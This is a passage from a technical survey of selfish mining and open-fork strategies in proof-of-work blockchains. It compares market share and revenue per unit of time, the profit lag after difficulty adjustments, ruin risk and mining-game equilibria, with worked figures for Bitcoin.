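A miner can combine these strategies. Nayak and colleagues compared the combinations by simulating 100 runs of 100,000 blocks for each choice of α, γ and strategy. No strategy was best under all conditions, and selfish mining itself was best only in a narrow range of them. A willingness to trail by one block helped larger miners, but a willingness to trail by two never did better in the simulations.

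*Stubborn Mining* reports gains of up to 25% over selfish mining, where a gain is the difference in market share divided by α. With α = 0.4 and γ = 0.9, the best stubborn strategy gained 23%, which is about 9% of all accepted blocks. The paper values this at $73,000 a day in 2015, when all miners together earned about $800,000 a day. This conversion assumes that the total stays at $800,000, so it holds only after the difficulty has adjusted.

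A miner that is both lead-stubborn and equal-fork-stubborn reaches the ceiling α/(1 − α) if γ = 1. It publishes one hidden block for every honest block, and all the honest miners switch to its branch, so each of its blocks displaces one of theirs. Ordinary selfish mining does not reach the ceiling, although *Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin* says it does. With α = 0.4 and γ = 1, Eyal and Sirer's formula gives selfish mining a market share of 0.567, while the ceiling is 0.667. Selfish mining falls short because it often publishes two blocks to displace one honest block.

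### Several selfish miners

All of these results assume that every other miner is honest. If several miners withhold blocks without cooperating, each must account for branches it cannot see. When one publishes its branch, another may respond with a longer one, so the leading chain can change several times before one branch prevails.

*Competing (Semi)-Selfish Miners in Bitcoin* (Marmolejo-Cossío, Brigham and colleagues, 2019) simplifies the problem by letting each miner hide at most two blocks. This *semi-selfish mining* gains slightly less than selfish mining. To gain from it, a lone miner needs more than 38% of the mining power at γ = 0, compared with 33% for selfish mining, and more than 26.8% at γ = 1/2, compared with 25%. The two-block limit makes it possible to calculate every miner's share exactly and to treat the choice between honest and semi-selfish mining as a game.

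For two miners with 24% each, the shares are:

| | Miner 1's share | Miner 2's share |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Only miner 1 withholds | 0.231 | 0.243 |
| Both withhold | 0.259 | 0.259 |

Each of the two miners does best to match the other, whether the other is honest or withholds blocks. Both being honest and both withholding are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither miner gains by changing its strategy alone, and both miners prefer the one in which they withhold. Their gain comes from the remaining honest miners, whose share drops from 0.52 to 0.48. This pattern appears when each of the two has between roughly 20% and 27% of the hash power.

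When the two miners instead have 23.5% and 34.5% of the hash power, the only equilibrium is for both to withhold blocks. The smaller miner then gets a share of 0.232, less than the 0.235 it would get if everyone mined honestly. It withholds because mining honestly against a withholding rival would leave it with only 0.224. Marmolejo-Cossío and colleagues call 23.5% a lower "profitability threshold", which is somewhat misleading because withholding only limits the smaller miner's losses in this case.

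A miner that can commit in advance to withholding blocks may also lead a rival to withhold. When two miners have 20% and 22.5% of the hash power, the only equilibrium is for both to mine honestly. But if the smaller miner commits to withholding, the larger one's best reply is to withhold too, and the smaller miner's market share rises to 20.2%.

Bai and colleagues allow longer hidden branches. They call selfish mining profitable if a miner's market share exceeds its share of hash power, and assume that honest miners divide evenly between competing branches. If each selfish miner can hide up to four blocks, a lone one needs 26.5% of the hash power to profit, two need 21.48% each, four need 15.5% each and eight need 11% each. Marmolejo-Cossío and colleagues also find a threshold of about 11% for eight miners.

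These figures suggest that fairly small pools could attack Bitcoin if they all withheld blocks at once. Eight miners with 11% each have 88% of the hash power, leaving only 12% honest. The honest share is 38% at the threshold for four miners and 57% at the threshold for two. Bai and colleagues give this shrinking honest share as the main reason the thresholds fall as more miners attack. A miner with 11% that started alone would lose market share unless γ were high, so the 11% threshold matters only if the others have already started or can be expected to join.

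Bai and colleagues also extend the search over ρ to a strategic miner that faces one ordinary selfish miner and cannot see the rival's hidden blocks. If the rival has 34% and each hides at most two blocks, the strategic miner's threshold falls from 29.44% to about 2%. A miner that small mostly mines honestly. When there is a fork, it works on the branch that contains its own blocks, which makes it harder for the rival to win ties. The rival loses share and everyone else gains some. A miner's share can thus exceed α because another miner has chosen a bad strategy.

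### How later papers justify the payoff

Most of the papers that use market share argue for it, usually in a sentence or two. Nayak and colleagues, Marmolejo-Cossío and colleagues, and Bar-Zur and colleagues all base their argument on the difficulty adjustment, as Eyal and Sirer do. Bai and colleagues give the most developed argument, a proof that absolute and relative revenue converge in the long run.

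*Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin* gives a different main reason: a miner wants a better return on its investment than its competitors get. It mentions the difficulty adjustment only in a footnote, as another possible motivation. A better return than its rivals does help a pool attract members. But a miner that wants to buy more machines needs income, and it gains nothing if its income merely falls less than everyone else's. For such a miner, the argument for maximising market share depends on the difficulty adjustment.

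The justification is harder to defend for games with several miners than for a lone attacker, because the shares in those games are long-run averages for fixed strategies. Marmolejo-Cossío and colleagues consider a miner that chooses its strategy at random, but they reject the idea because withholding blocks becomes profitable only after the difficulty adjusts, and by then an opponent would have noticed and responded. The same delay affects their other results. If two miners both begin to withhold, each has to bear the initial loss while trusting the other to continue, and the table of shares does not reflect this.

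Later papers apply the payoff beyond Bitcoin's design. *Fully Automated Selfish Mining Analysis in Efficient Proof Systems Blockchains* (2024) uses expected relative revenue for blockchains that replace hashing with proofs requiring less computation, and again reduces the ratio to ordinary average-reward problems. *Automated Selfish Mining Analysis for DAG-Based PoW Consensus Protocols* (2025) studies proof-of-work systems in which a block can refer to several predecessors, and uses Bar-Zur and colleagues' method to maximise reward per unit of progress. The mathematics carries over easily to such systems, but each one needs its own economic argument, which depends on how the protocol controls the rate of rewards.

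## When does selfish mining raise revenue per unit of time?

With γ = 0, selfish mining gives a miner with 40% of the hash power a market share of 48.4%, but it also slows the chain down. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco objected in 2018 that a business depends on its profit per unit of time. Since hiding blocks does not change a miner's costs per hour, they compare strategies by revenue per hour.

### Revenue per attack cycle

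Revenue per hour can be measured by dividing a strategy into *attack cycles*. A cycle starts when everyone is mining on top of the same block and ends the next time this happens. Under honest mining every cycle lasts one block, but under selfish mining the length varies. *Selfish Mining and Dyck Words in Bitcoin and Ethereum Networks* (Grunspan and Pérez-Marco, 2019) gives the example SSSHSHH, where S is a block found by the selfish miner and H is an honest one. The selfish miner builds a lead of three blocks, which falls to two and then returns to three. When two honest blocks in a row cut the lead to one, the selfish miner publishes its whole branch. Miners have found seven blocks in this cycle, but only the selfish miner's four join the chain.

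Let R be the miner's revenue from a cycle and T the cycle's length. After n cycles the miner has earned (R₁ + … + Rₙ)/(T₁ + … + Tₙ) per unit of time. Dividing the numerator and denominator by n turns both into averages, so by the law of large numbers the fraction approaches E[R]/E[T], the expected revenue of a cycle divided by its expected length. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco rank strategies by this ratio. Market share divides the same numerator, counted in blocks, by the expected number of accepted blocks, so it doesn't depend on how long the cycle takes.

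For a selfish miner with α = 0.4 and γ = 0, cycles fall into four types.

| Blocks in order | Probability | Found | Accepted | Selfish miner's accepted blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.600 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| SHS | 0.096 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| SHH | 0.144 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| SS, then more | 0.160 | 7 on average | 4 on average | 4 on average |
| Average over all cycles | | 2.44 | 1.72 | 0.832 |

In cycles that begin with SS, the selfish miner starts with a lead of two blocks. Each turn, the honest miners find 0.6 blocks on average and the selfish miner finds 0.4, so the lead shrinks by 0.2. It takes five turns on average to fall to one, when the selfish miner publishes. In those five turns, the selfish miner finds an average of two more blocks, for a total of four, and the honest miners find three, which are wasted.

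While the difficulty is still set for honest mining, a turn takes ten minutes and a cycle 24.4 minutes on average. The selfish miner earns 0.832/2.44 = 0.341 blocks per ten minutes, less than the 0.4 it would earn by mining honestly, even though its market share is 0.832/1.72 = 48.4%.

### Why nothing beats honest mining at a fixed difficulty

Grunspan and Pérez-Marco prove more generally that no strategy earns more per unit of time than honest mining as long as the difficulty stays fixed. They assume very little about the strategy.

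A miner collects rewards only for blocks it has found, so its revenue from a cycle, in block rewards, is at most the number of blocks it finds during the cycle. At a fixed difficulty, it finds an average of α blocks every ten minutes, whichever block it tries to extend and whatever it keeps secret. If every cycle lasted exactly an hour, it would find 6α blocks per cycle on average, so no strategy could earn more than α per ten minutes on average.

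The difficulty is that the miner decides when a cycle ends, and it can decide in the light of its luck so far. It might, for instance, end every cycle the moment it finds a block, so that no cycle is ever empty-handed. But such a cycle lasts 1/α times ten minutes on average and contains one block, which is again α per ten minutes. The general result is Doob's stopping theorem. Take the number of blocks the miner has found and subtract the number it should have expected by now. The difference behaves like a gambler's winnings in a fair game, and no rule for leaving a fair game gives an expected profit if the rule uses only what has already happened and the average playing time is finite. The expected number of blocks found in a cycle is therefore α times the expected length of the cycle in units of ten minutes, for every stopping rule. Dividing by that length gives

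E[R]/E[T] ≤ α blocks per ten minutes.

Honest mining reaches this bound because an honest miner collects the reward for every block it finds (the model ignores accidental forks). In the example, the selfish miner finds 0.4 × 2.44 = 0.976 blocks per cycle and collects the reward for 0.832. The difference of 0.144 comes from SHH cycles, in each of which it loses one block. In general, the loss is (1 − γ)α(1 − α)² blocks per cycle, so selfish mining earns as much as honest mining at a fixed difficulty only if γ = 1.

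The proof assumes that the miner's hash power stays constant, that its costs per hour do not depend on the strategy, and that cycles have a finite average length. For selfish mining, the last assumption holds only if α is below one half. Blocks may carry different fees, as long as the fees are independent of how many blocks the miner gets accepted. The miner must also have no other source of income, such as paying a merchant and then reversing the payment. Doger and Ulukus found an exception in some attacks on mining pools, where a miner can enlarge its claim on a pooled reward while it hides the block.

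Grunspan and Pérez-Marco add that a network with steady hash power could do without difficulty adjustments, which would make honest mining permanently optimal. Bitcoin's hash power is not steady, as its large difficulty adjustments in November 2026 show.

### How the adjustment reverses the result

In the example, the chain gains 1.72 blocks for every 2.44 that miners find, so the first epoch takes 2.44/1.72 = 1.42 times as long as it should, or 19.9 days. The difficulty then falls by 29.5%, and miners find blocks 1.42 times as fast. A cycle contains the same blocks as before but lasts 17.2 minutes instead of 24.4, and the selfish miner earns 0.832/1.72 = 0.484 blocks per ten minutes, compared with 0.4 if everyone had mined honestly all along.

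The theorem still holds inside each epoch, because the difficulty is fixed there. At the lowered difficulty, honest mining would earn the miner 0.4 × 1.42 = 0.567 blocks per ten minutes, compared with 0.484 from selfish mining. But the honest epoch would end after 9.9 days, and the difficulty would then return to its old level. So a selfish miner gives up revenue in every epoch, including the profitable ones, in exchange for a low difficulty in the next, which is why Grunspan and Pérez-Marco call selfish mining an attack on the difficulty adjustment.

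Davidson and Diamond (2020), in *On the Profitability of Selfish Mining Against Multiple Difficulty Adjustment Algorithms*, describe the attack in the same way and infer that it may work differently on currencies that adjust difficulty differently. One of these is Bitcoin Cash, which split off from Bitcoin. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco (2020), in *Profit Lag and Alternate Network Mining*, report that Bitcoin Cash resets its difficulty at every block from the timestamps of the previous 144 blocks, about a day's worth. A selfish miner there would wait days for the lower difficulty, rather than weeks as on Bitcoin.

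The loss and the later gain have a common source, the orphaned blocks. Let s be the fraction of all orphans that belong to the selfish miner, and recall that 1/D is the number of blocks found for each one accepted, so that 1/D − 1 is the number of orphans per accepted block. In the first epoch the miner loses its own orphans, which amount to

s(1/D − 1)

of an epoch's total rewards. After the adjustment it still loses them. But the network now finds the orphans in no extra time, and honest mining would have paid the miner α blocks for each ten minutes thus saved. Its gain in each later epoch is therefore

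(α − s)(1/D − 1).

This gain is positive if s is smaller than α. In the example, each cycle produces an average of 0.72 orphans, including 0.144 of the selfish miner's own, so s = 0.2. Because s is half of α, the loss and gain are equal, at 0.2 × 0.419 = 0.084 of an epoch's rewards. For Eyal and Sirer's strategy in general, s = (1 − γ)(1 − 2α).

### The profit lag

An attacker that starts right after a difficulty adjustment is behind by 0.084 of an epoch's rewards when the first epoch ends. That is 169 blocks, or about $34 million of subsidy at the price of $64,115 that bitcoin reached in November 2026. It then recovers 169 blocks every two weeks. It breaks even after 1.42 + 1 = 2.42 standard epochs, or 34 days. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco call this the *profit lag*, the time until the attacker's total revenue not only catches up with honest mining but stays ahead. For a miner that keeps to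 one strategy, the lag in standard epochs is

1/D + s/(α − s).

The table gives the result in days for Eyal and Sirer's strategy.

| α | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | never | never | 71 |
| 0.20 | never | never | 22 |
| 0.30 | never | 46 | 20 |
| 0.35 | 103 | 29 | 20 |
| 0.40 | 34 | 25 | 21 |
| 0.45 | 26 | 24 | 22 |

The lag is very long just above the threshold, where s is almost as large as α and each epoch recovers only a small part of the initial loss. It drops quickly as α rises. Doger and Ulukus computed the lag for all combinations of α and γ and found that it is under eight weeks for a wide range of them, contrary to a common belief. With γ = 0, a miner needs about 37% of the hash power to break even within eight weeks. For large miners the lag is mostly the length of the first epoch, which grows with α because a larger attacker orphans more blocks. Grunspan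 and Pérez-Marco find that for γ = 1/2 the shortest lag is about 24 days, at α ≈ 43%.

They recommend starting the attack just after a difficulty adjustment, so that it has the greatest effect on the next one. In the example, however, a miner that starts when half the epoch's blocks are in place breaks even sooner, after 31 days instead of 34, because the difficulty falls part of the way after only ten days.

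A strategy with a higher market share can take longer to break even. Doger and Ulukus study a family of strategies that differ in how long the attacker matches the honest branch before overriding it. For α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the member with the largest share never overrides, so it is the equal-fork-stubborn strategy of Nayak and colleagues. Its share is 10.205% by a formula of Grunspan and Pérez-Marco, compared with 10.184% for selfish mining. It also orphans more blocks than selfish mining, so its first-epoch loss is 23% larger, while its gain in each later epoch is only 11% larger. It breaks even after 77 days, six days later than selfish mining, and its total revenue overtakes selfish mining's only after about 131 days. A miner that expects to be caught or copied within a few months should prefer selfish mining, despite its smaller share.

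All these figures are expected values, and a small attacker could hardly check them against its own results. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, selfish mining yields 3.7 extra blocks per epoch once the difficulty has adjusted. An honest miner of that size finds about 202 blocks in two weeks, with a standard deviation of 14, so the attacker would need more than two years of data before the gain exceeded two standard deviations. In the example with α = 0.4, the gain is 169 blocks per epoch and the standard deviation is 28, so the gain would be clear within one epoch.

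Grunspan and Pérez-Marco think the lag explains why nobody had carried out the strategy by 2020. They argue that no miner would accept weeks of losses on the assumption that mining conditions stay the same, and in particular that the lower difficulty attracts no new miners. In the example, though, newcomers who intend to mine honestly have no reason to join, because an honest miner's machine earns 14% less after the adjustment than before the attack, in spite of the lower difficulty. Mining conditions are still uncertain, but Doger and Ulukus expect some honest miners to leave, which would increase the attacker's share further.

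### Intermittent selfish mining

Even if honest mining pays best at any given difficulty, an attacker might lower the difficulty in one epoch and profit from it in the next. In *Selfish Mining Re-Examined*, Negy, Rizun and Sirer (2020) propose such a strategy, called *intermittent selfish mining*, in which the miner alternates between hiding blocks for one epoch and mining honestly for the next. They argue that selfish mining can therefore pay even for a miner that never hides a block while the difficulty is low. In their simulations, a miner with more than 37% of the hash power earns more this way than by mining honestly, even under the assumptions least favourable to it. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco give the exact threshold as 36.5% for γ = 0.

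In the example, the miner ends its selfish epoch 169 blocks behind where honest mining would have put it. It then mines honestly for an epoch of 9.9 days, earning 0.567 blocks per ten minutes, and is 69 blocks ahead on day 30. A miner that stopped there would have made a profit in a month. But the difficulty has returned to its starting level, and the miner loses another 169 blocks in the next selfish epoch, so by day 50 it is 100 blocks behind.

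Doger and Ulukus also analyse a "smart" version, which they credit to Sarenche, Zhang and colleagues. The miner hides blocks for the first half of every epoch and mines honestly for the second half. It loses only half as much at the start. All epochs after the first are alike, so the difficulty stays level and each lasts two weeks. Doger and Ulukus's formulas give the following results for the example.

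| | Selfish | Intermittent | Smart intermittent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest shortfall | 169 blocks, day 20 | 169 blocks, day 20 | 84 blocks, day 10 |
| First draws level with honest mining | day 34 | day 27 | day 31 |
| Stays ahead of honest mining | from day 34 | from day 81 | from day 31 |
| Falls behind selfish mining for good | | day 36 | day 34 |
| Long-run revenue per ten minutes | 0.484 blocks | 0.416 blocks | 0.442 blocks |

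Both variants catch up with honest mining a few days before selfish mining does, but selfish mining overtakes them within days. Doger and Ulukus find that, for most values of α and γ, selfish mining also overtakes the intermittent strategy within about five weeks, often before the intermittent miner is safely ahead of honest mining. Where the intermittent strategy keeps its advantage longer, its profit lag is very long.

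Intermittent selfish mining is never the most profitable strategy in the long run. Its alternating epochs last at least two weeks on average, so the miner's revenue per standard epoch is at most (G + α)/2, which is less than G whenever G exceeds α. So whenever intermittent selfish mining beats honest mining, uninterrupted selfish mining beats both. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco prove this with a slightly different inequality.

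Negy and colleagues claimed that Grunspan and Pérez-Marco had miscalculated the profit lag, but the two groups' numbers barely differ. For α = 0.1, the simulations by Negy and colleagues put the first epoch at 15.29 days, and the formula gives 15.287. The dispute is about what "profitable" means. Negy and colleagues count the intermittent miner as profitable because it is ahead at the end of every second epoch, whereas Grunspan and Pérez-Marco ask when it is ahead for good. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this takes about 13 difficulty adjustments, or more than six months, compared with five adjustments for ordinary selfish mining. The date when the miner is first ahead matters to an attacker that plans to strike once and stop, while the lag matters to one that plans to continue.

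### Running out of money during the lag

A miner reaches the profitable epochs only if it can pay its bills until then. Whether it can depends on its profit margin, which a comparison of revenue alone leaves out. In the example, income falls by 15% for 20 days. If costs are 60% of an honest miner's income, the attacker stays in profit during those days. If they are 95%, it spends 112 block rewards more than it earns before the difficulty adjusts. It would also need reserves against bad luck, since even an honest miner's block count over that period has a standard deviation of 34. Once the difficulty has fallen, the same miner recovers its losses in about a week and then earns five times its honest profit. The miners with the thinnest margins have the most to gain proportionally, but they are also the most likely to go broke before the difficulty adjusts.

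Albrecher and Goffard (2020), in *On the profitability of selfish blockchain mining under consideration of ruin*, borrow the mathematics of insurance to study this risk. Their miner starts with a reserve u, pays costs at a steady rate c and receives a reward b whenever one of its blocks is accepted. It is ruined when the money reaches zero. An honest miner that finds blocks at rate λ and makes a profit on average has a probability e^(−θu) of ever being ruined, where θ is the positive solution of

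cθ = λ(1 − e^(−bθ)).

By their figures for January 2020, a miner with 10% of the hash power, paying six cents per kilowatt-hour, spent about 92% of its income on electricity. By this formula, it needed a reserve of about 17 block rewards, then worth $1.5 million, to keep its lifetime risk of ruin at 5%.

Their selfish miner follows a simplified strategy, publishing as soon as it has two hidden blocks. They chose this strategy partly because the original has no tractable solution and partly because they doubt that a miner could afford to postpone its income for longer. At a fixed difficulty, the selfish miner always does worse than an honest one, as the theorem implies. Withholding blocks also increases the risk of ruin, even if γ = 1, when the miner loses no blocks, because its rewards arrive later but its bills are still due at the same time.

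Albrecher and Goffard then add a difficulty adjustment and consider a miner that withholds blocks for one epoch and mines honestly for the next, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.5. By their formulas, this miner collects 0.171 of an epoch's rewards over the two epochs, while honest mining would have earned 0.201 in the same time. Its costs are the same, so its expected profit is lower at every electricity price, unless ruin cuts its losses short by ending the business. Albrecher and Goffard nevertheless conclude that withholding can be advisable when honest mining loses money, which in their setting means an electricity price above 6.5 cents. This is probably because the profit they state for a withholding miner with ample funds covers only the second epoch and leaves out the loss in the first.

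Their conclusion does hold for a stronger attacker. Suppose the miner with α = 0.4 and γ = 0 has costs equal to 105% of its honest income. If it mines honestly, it loses 0.02 blocks per ten minutes indefinitely. If it mines selfishly, it loses about 226 block rewards in the first 20 days, then makes a profit of 0.064 blocks per ten minutes. The attack therefore makes this miner viable, provided it can find roughly $45 million to cover its losses in the first epoch.

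## Does the objective matter when miners fork openly and hide nothing?

A miner can also orphan other miners' blocks by forking openly, which means building on an older block without hiding its own blocks. This gains less than selfish mining because everyone can see the fork and the miner loses every block on its branch if it has to give up. Whether it gains anything depends on the objective. A miner maximising market share gains if it has more than about 42% of the hash power. A miner maximising profit per turn gains only if it has more than half, at least when its running costs are low.

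### The game with nothing hidden

In *Blockchain Mining Games*, Kiayias, Koutsoupias and colleagues study one strategic miner with hash power share α, while everyone else mines honestly. The honest miners all extend the same block, so they act as a single opponent. The position is a pair (a, b), where a is the length of the strategic miner's branch and b the length of the honest miners' branch, both counted from the last block that everybody accepts. The honest miners stay on their own branch in a tie and switch once the other branch is longer, so the strategic miner wins when a = b + 1.

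Suppose an honest miner finds a block. The strategic miner ignores it and keeps building on the previous block, so the position is (0, 1). If the strategic miner finds the next two blocks, its branch is longer and the honest block drops out of the chain. The result is the same as in the "1+2" strategy, but here the miner starts one block behind. If the honest miners find the next block instead, the strategic miner is two blocks behind and has none on its own branch.

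Kiayias and colleagues define the payoff as the miner's share of all paid blocks, because only one block at each height of the chain earns a reward. For every block by which the chain grows, their calculation subtracts the miner's long-run share from its reward, much like the search over ρ for hidden blocks. It subtracts nothing for turns in which the miner extends a branch that is not yet the longer one, which can make a fork worthwhile.

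They prove that honest mining is the best reply to honest mining if α is at most 0.361, the root of 2α² = (1 − α)³. In this range, ignoring one honest block is worthwhile only if the miner would continue after a second arrives. But a miner two blocks behind with none of its own does better to give up, so it should not ignore the first block either.

They also prove that a miner with at least 45.5% of the hash power gains share from a simple fork. The miner tries to replace the newest honest block. If the honest branch reaches three blocks, the miner accepts the first two and tries to replace the third. Computing the best strategy numerically, they put the exact threshold at 41.8%. The threshold is higher if blocks become final sooner. It is 50% if a block becomes final after two more blocks, 45.4% after three and 42.2% after ten. Bitcoin's limit of 100 blocks is therefore practically the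 same as no limit.

With hidden blocks and γ = 0, honest mining stops being the best reply at slightly below 1/3 of the hash power. *Blockchain Mining Games* also studies a game in which a miner must announce each block it finds but can stop others from building on it until it chooses to release it. Kiayias and colleagues prove that honest mining is the best reply in this game up to 0.308, and they put the actual threshold near 0.33. Selfish mining thus gets nearly all its advantage from delaying the use of a block, rather than from keeping the block secret.

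In *Blockchain Mining Games with Pay Forward* (2019), miners can pass part of their reward to whoever extends their block, which makes building on other miners' blocks more attractive. In the paper's experiments, this raises the threshold for open forking to about 0.44 and for delayed release to about 0.38. For networks of many small miners with communication delays, *Mean Field Analysis of Blockchain Systems* (2026) proves that following the longest chain is an equilibrium. Under certain conditions, it is also the only strategy that maximises the chain growth D, the fraction of blocks that end up on that chain.

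### Two branches as a Markov chain

Jofré and colleagues use the same positions to calculate both payoffs for a given strategy. A strategy, which they call a *capitulation policy*, specifies the positions in which the miner will give up if it loses the next race, and how many of the opponent's most recent blocks it will then try to replace. The *gap tolerance* g is the largest deficit at which the miner keeps working on its own branch. With g = 1, the miner continues when one block behind and gives up when two behind.

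Each race moves the game to one of two new positions, with probabilities α and 1 − α, so the positions form a Markov chain. Every position the miner can reach can lead to every other, so the chain has a unique stationary distribution, which gives the long-run fraction of turns that begin in each position. Blocks become accepted only when one side gives up. Multiplying the number of blocks each side gets accepted at each such moment by how often that moment occurs in the long run, then summing, gives each side's accepted blocks per turn. D and G are calculated from these.

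Take a miner with 45% that has a gap tolerance of 1 and accepts the whole honest branch when it gives up. The branches are level at the start of 64.5% of turns, and the miner is one block behind at the start of the other 35.5%. If the branches are level at length ℓ, the miner wins the next race with probability 0.45 and collects ℓ + 1 blocks. Write β for 1 − α. Adding up over all lengths gives

GD = α / [(1 + β)(1 − αβ)] and G = α / [α + β²(2 − αβ)].

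With α = 0.45, the chain grows by 0.840 blocks per turn, and the miner's share is 0.459. Its revenue per turn is 0.386, compared with 0.45 from honest mining. In this family of strategies, a tolerance of 1 is best for a miner of this size. A tolerance of 3 yields a share of 0.451, and as the tolerance rises further, the miner eventually loses nearly all its blocks.

### What each payoff recommends

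Jofré and colleagues prove that honest mining is an equilibrium if miners have no running costs and maximise revenue per turn. As with hidden blocks, this is because no miner can earn rewards for more blocks than it finds. The result holds for any share of the hash power, even above one half. Arenas, Reutter and colleagues (2020), in *Cryptocurrency Mining Games with Economic Discount and Decreasing Rewards*, find the same when they count rewards in absolute terms, so long as the reward per block stays constant. If the reward falls over time, as in Bitcoin, miners with nearly half the hash power gain from forking, presumably because Bitcoin ties the subsidy to the height of the chain, so slowing the chain postpones the next cut.

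These results leave out accidental forks. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco study a miner who is one block behind after its own block lost out in such a fork. With a charge of α per turn, as at a fixed difficulty, they find that the miner should keep working on its own block only if it has more than 42.91% of the hash power. On these terms, a miner with no block at stake never gains from starting a fork, but one that already has a block on the losing branch may be able to rescue it. For a miner with 45% and a tolerance of 1, persisting is worth only about 0.03 of a block reward, and only 0.31% of blocks were orphaned in 2014–2017.

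Grunspan and Pérez-Marco regard their threshold as consistent with the bounds of 0.361 and 0.455 in *Blockchain Mining Games*. But those bounds are for a miner that starts forks deliberately and maximises market share, so the two thresholds apply to different problems. The exact figures, 0.429 and 0.418, also differ by more than rounding could explain.

In their case study, Jofré and colleagues compare the payoffs for miners with a constant gap tolerance and running costs of about 5% of honest income. By market share, forking becomes worthwhile at around α = 0.42 in their plots. (Their formula gives 0.430 for this family of strategies; the slightly better strategies in *Blockchain Mining Games* vary the gap tolerance with the length of the branch.) By profit per turn, forking is worthwhile only above 0.5, and between 0.5 and 0.6 only for a miner with a very high gap tolerance. Jofré and colleagues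 base their advice to decide by revenue per turn on this comparison.

This table applies their formulas to a few cases, with running costs at 5% of honest income. Profits are in block rewards, and the last column assumes the difficulty has adjusted.

| Hash power share | Strategy | Chain growth D | Market share G | Profit per turn | Profit per ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Honest | 1 | 0.450 | 0.4275 | 0.4275 |
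| 0.45 | Tolerance 1 | 0.840 | 0.459 | 0.3669 | 0.4366 |
| 0.55 | Honest | 1 | 0.550 | 0.5225 | 0.5225 |
| 0.55 | Tolerance 10 | 0.583 | 0.860 | 0.4851 | 0.8324 |
| 0.55 | Tolerance 22 | 0.554 | 0.971 | 0.5233 | 0.9439 |
| 0.65 | Honest | 1 | 0.650 | 0.6175 | 0.6175 |
| 0.65 | Tolerance 10 | 0.652 | 0.995 | 0.6274 | 0.9628 |

If a miner with 55% of the hash power and a tolerance of 10 followed the advice of Jofré and colleagues, it would go back to honest mining and give up more than a third of its profit. With a tolerance of 22, the two strategies earn almost the same per turn, but forking earns 81% more per ten minutes. Profit per turn doesn't account for the extra turns that fit into an hour after the difficulty adjustment. Profit per ten minutes is then G − k, where k = cT is the miner's cost per accepted block, so it rises whenever share does.

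Their profit formula also shows when the two measures agree. Forking earns more per turn than honest mining if D(G − k) > α − k, which rearranges to

k > (α − GD) / (1 − D).

The right-hand side is s, the miner's fraction of the orphans, because the numerator is the number of its own blocks orphaned per turn and the denominator is the number of all blocks orphaned per turn. In the 100-block example, s = 0.05/0.2, which gives the cost threshold of 0.25 found earlier. Market share rises under the weaker condition α > s. After the adjustment, each orphan saves the miner ten minutes. If the miner maximises profit per turn, those minutes are worth k, what it would have spent on them. If it maximises profit per hour, they are worth α, what it could have earned in them. A miner that makes money from honest mining has k < α, so it is more cautious when it maximises profit per turn.

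For the actual fork with α = 0.45 and a tolerance of 1, s is 0.402. Forking then earns more profit per turn than honest mining only if costs exceed 89% of honest income. Costs in the case study are far lower, at 5%, but Albrecher and Goffard estimated 92% for electricity alone in 2020. When margins are thin, the threshold for profit per turn falls from one half towards the threshold for market share.

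The threshold of one half at low costs comes from a limiting case. A miner with a majority of the hash power that never abandons its own branch eventually wins every fork. It keeps all its blocks and the honest miners keep none, so G = 1 and D = α. Its profit per turn is α(1 − k), which exceeds the honest profit of α − k by k(1 − α). This advantage is zero without costs and small when costs are low. A miner with less than half the hash power cannot use this strategy, because its branch would eventually fall too far behind to catch up.

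Even by market share, open forking is a poor attack for a minority miner. With 45% of the hash power and a tolerance of 1, the long-run gain is 2% of income. In the first epoch, the miner earns 14% less than it would by mining honestly, and needs about 134 days to break even, compared with 26 days for selfish mining.

### Driving honest miners out, and how long it takes

Jofré and colleagues find that a strong, patient miner can push the honest miners into loss. If the strategic miner has more than 65% of the hash power and a tolerance of 10, the honest miners cannot cover their costs, even if those costs are only 5% of what they would earn if everyone mined honestly. By the same formulas, honest miners with 35% of the hash power end up with 0.5% of the accepted blocks, while their costs equal 1.75% of all block rewards. As the strategic miner's tolerance rises further, the hash power it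 needs approaches one half. Honest miners with thinner margins would start making losses much sooner. When a miner with 45% of the hash power begins to fork with a tolerance of 1, the others' income drops by 17% until the difficulty adjusts, but afterwards they are only 1.7% worse off.

Miners would see these long-run averages only if the game settles fast enough. Jofré and colleagues measure this by the *mixing time*, the number of turns until the probability of any set of positions is within 0.001 of its long-run value, wherever the game began. If a miner with tolerance g finds g + 1 blocks in a row, which has probability α^(g+1), any fork ends and the game restarts, whatever happened before. From this they derive an upper bound on the mixing time, and hence the hash power share that guarantees settling within 10,000 turns.

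| Gap tolerance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash power share needed | 3.7% | 12.7% | 22.9% | 40.1% | 52.2% | 64.2% |

With ten-minute turns, 10,000 turns take about 70 days. After the adjustment, with D = 0.65, they take about 45.

A miner with 45% and a tolerance of 1 settles within 62 turns, or about ten hours. The wait for the difficulty adjustment matters much more than the mixing time for the strategies a minority miner would want to use, but the mixing time matters more for a majority miner. In the example with 65%, the honest miners win a fork only about once in 6,500 turns, or roughly once a month after the adjustment, and collect some 20 blocks at once. Their average income is positive, but most of them would go weeks without any.

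Patience also risks letting both branches grow very long. If both reach 100 blocks, the length at which rewards can be spent, neither side may be willing to give up. Jofré and colleagues call a strategy safe if the branches would take at least 100 million turns on average to get that long, around a thousand years at five minutes per turn. Tolerances of up to 4 are safe at any hash power share. But a miner with 55% needs a tolerance of 22 before forking pays per turn, and at that tolerance their path-counting method has both branches reaching 100 blocks after about 50,000 turns, or roughly half a year. At that point their model forces one side to give up, which real miners might not do.

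### Forks between miners who care about the coin's value

The models so far give every accepted block the same value and let one miner deviate while the rest follow the longest chain. *The Blockchain Folk Theorem* (Biais, Bisière and colleagues, 2019) drops both assumptions. Each miner must sell their coins and leave at a random time, and maximises the expected value of the rewards collected by then. A reward on a chain with K active miners is worth V(K), which rises with K. It is zero if fewer than two miners support the chain, because a currency that nobody else accepts is worthless.

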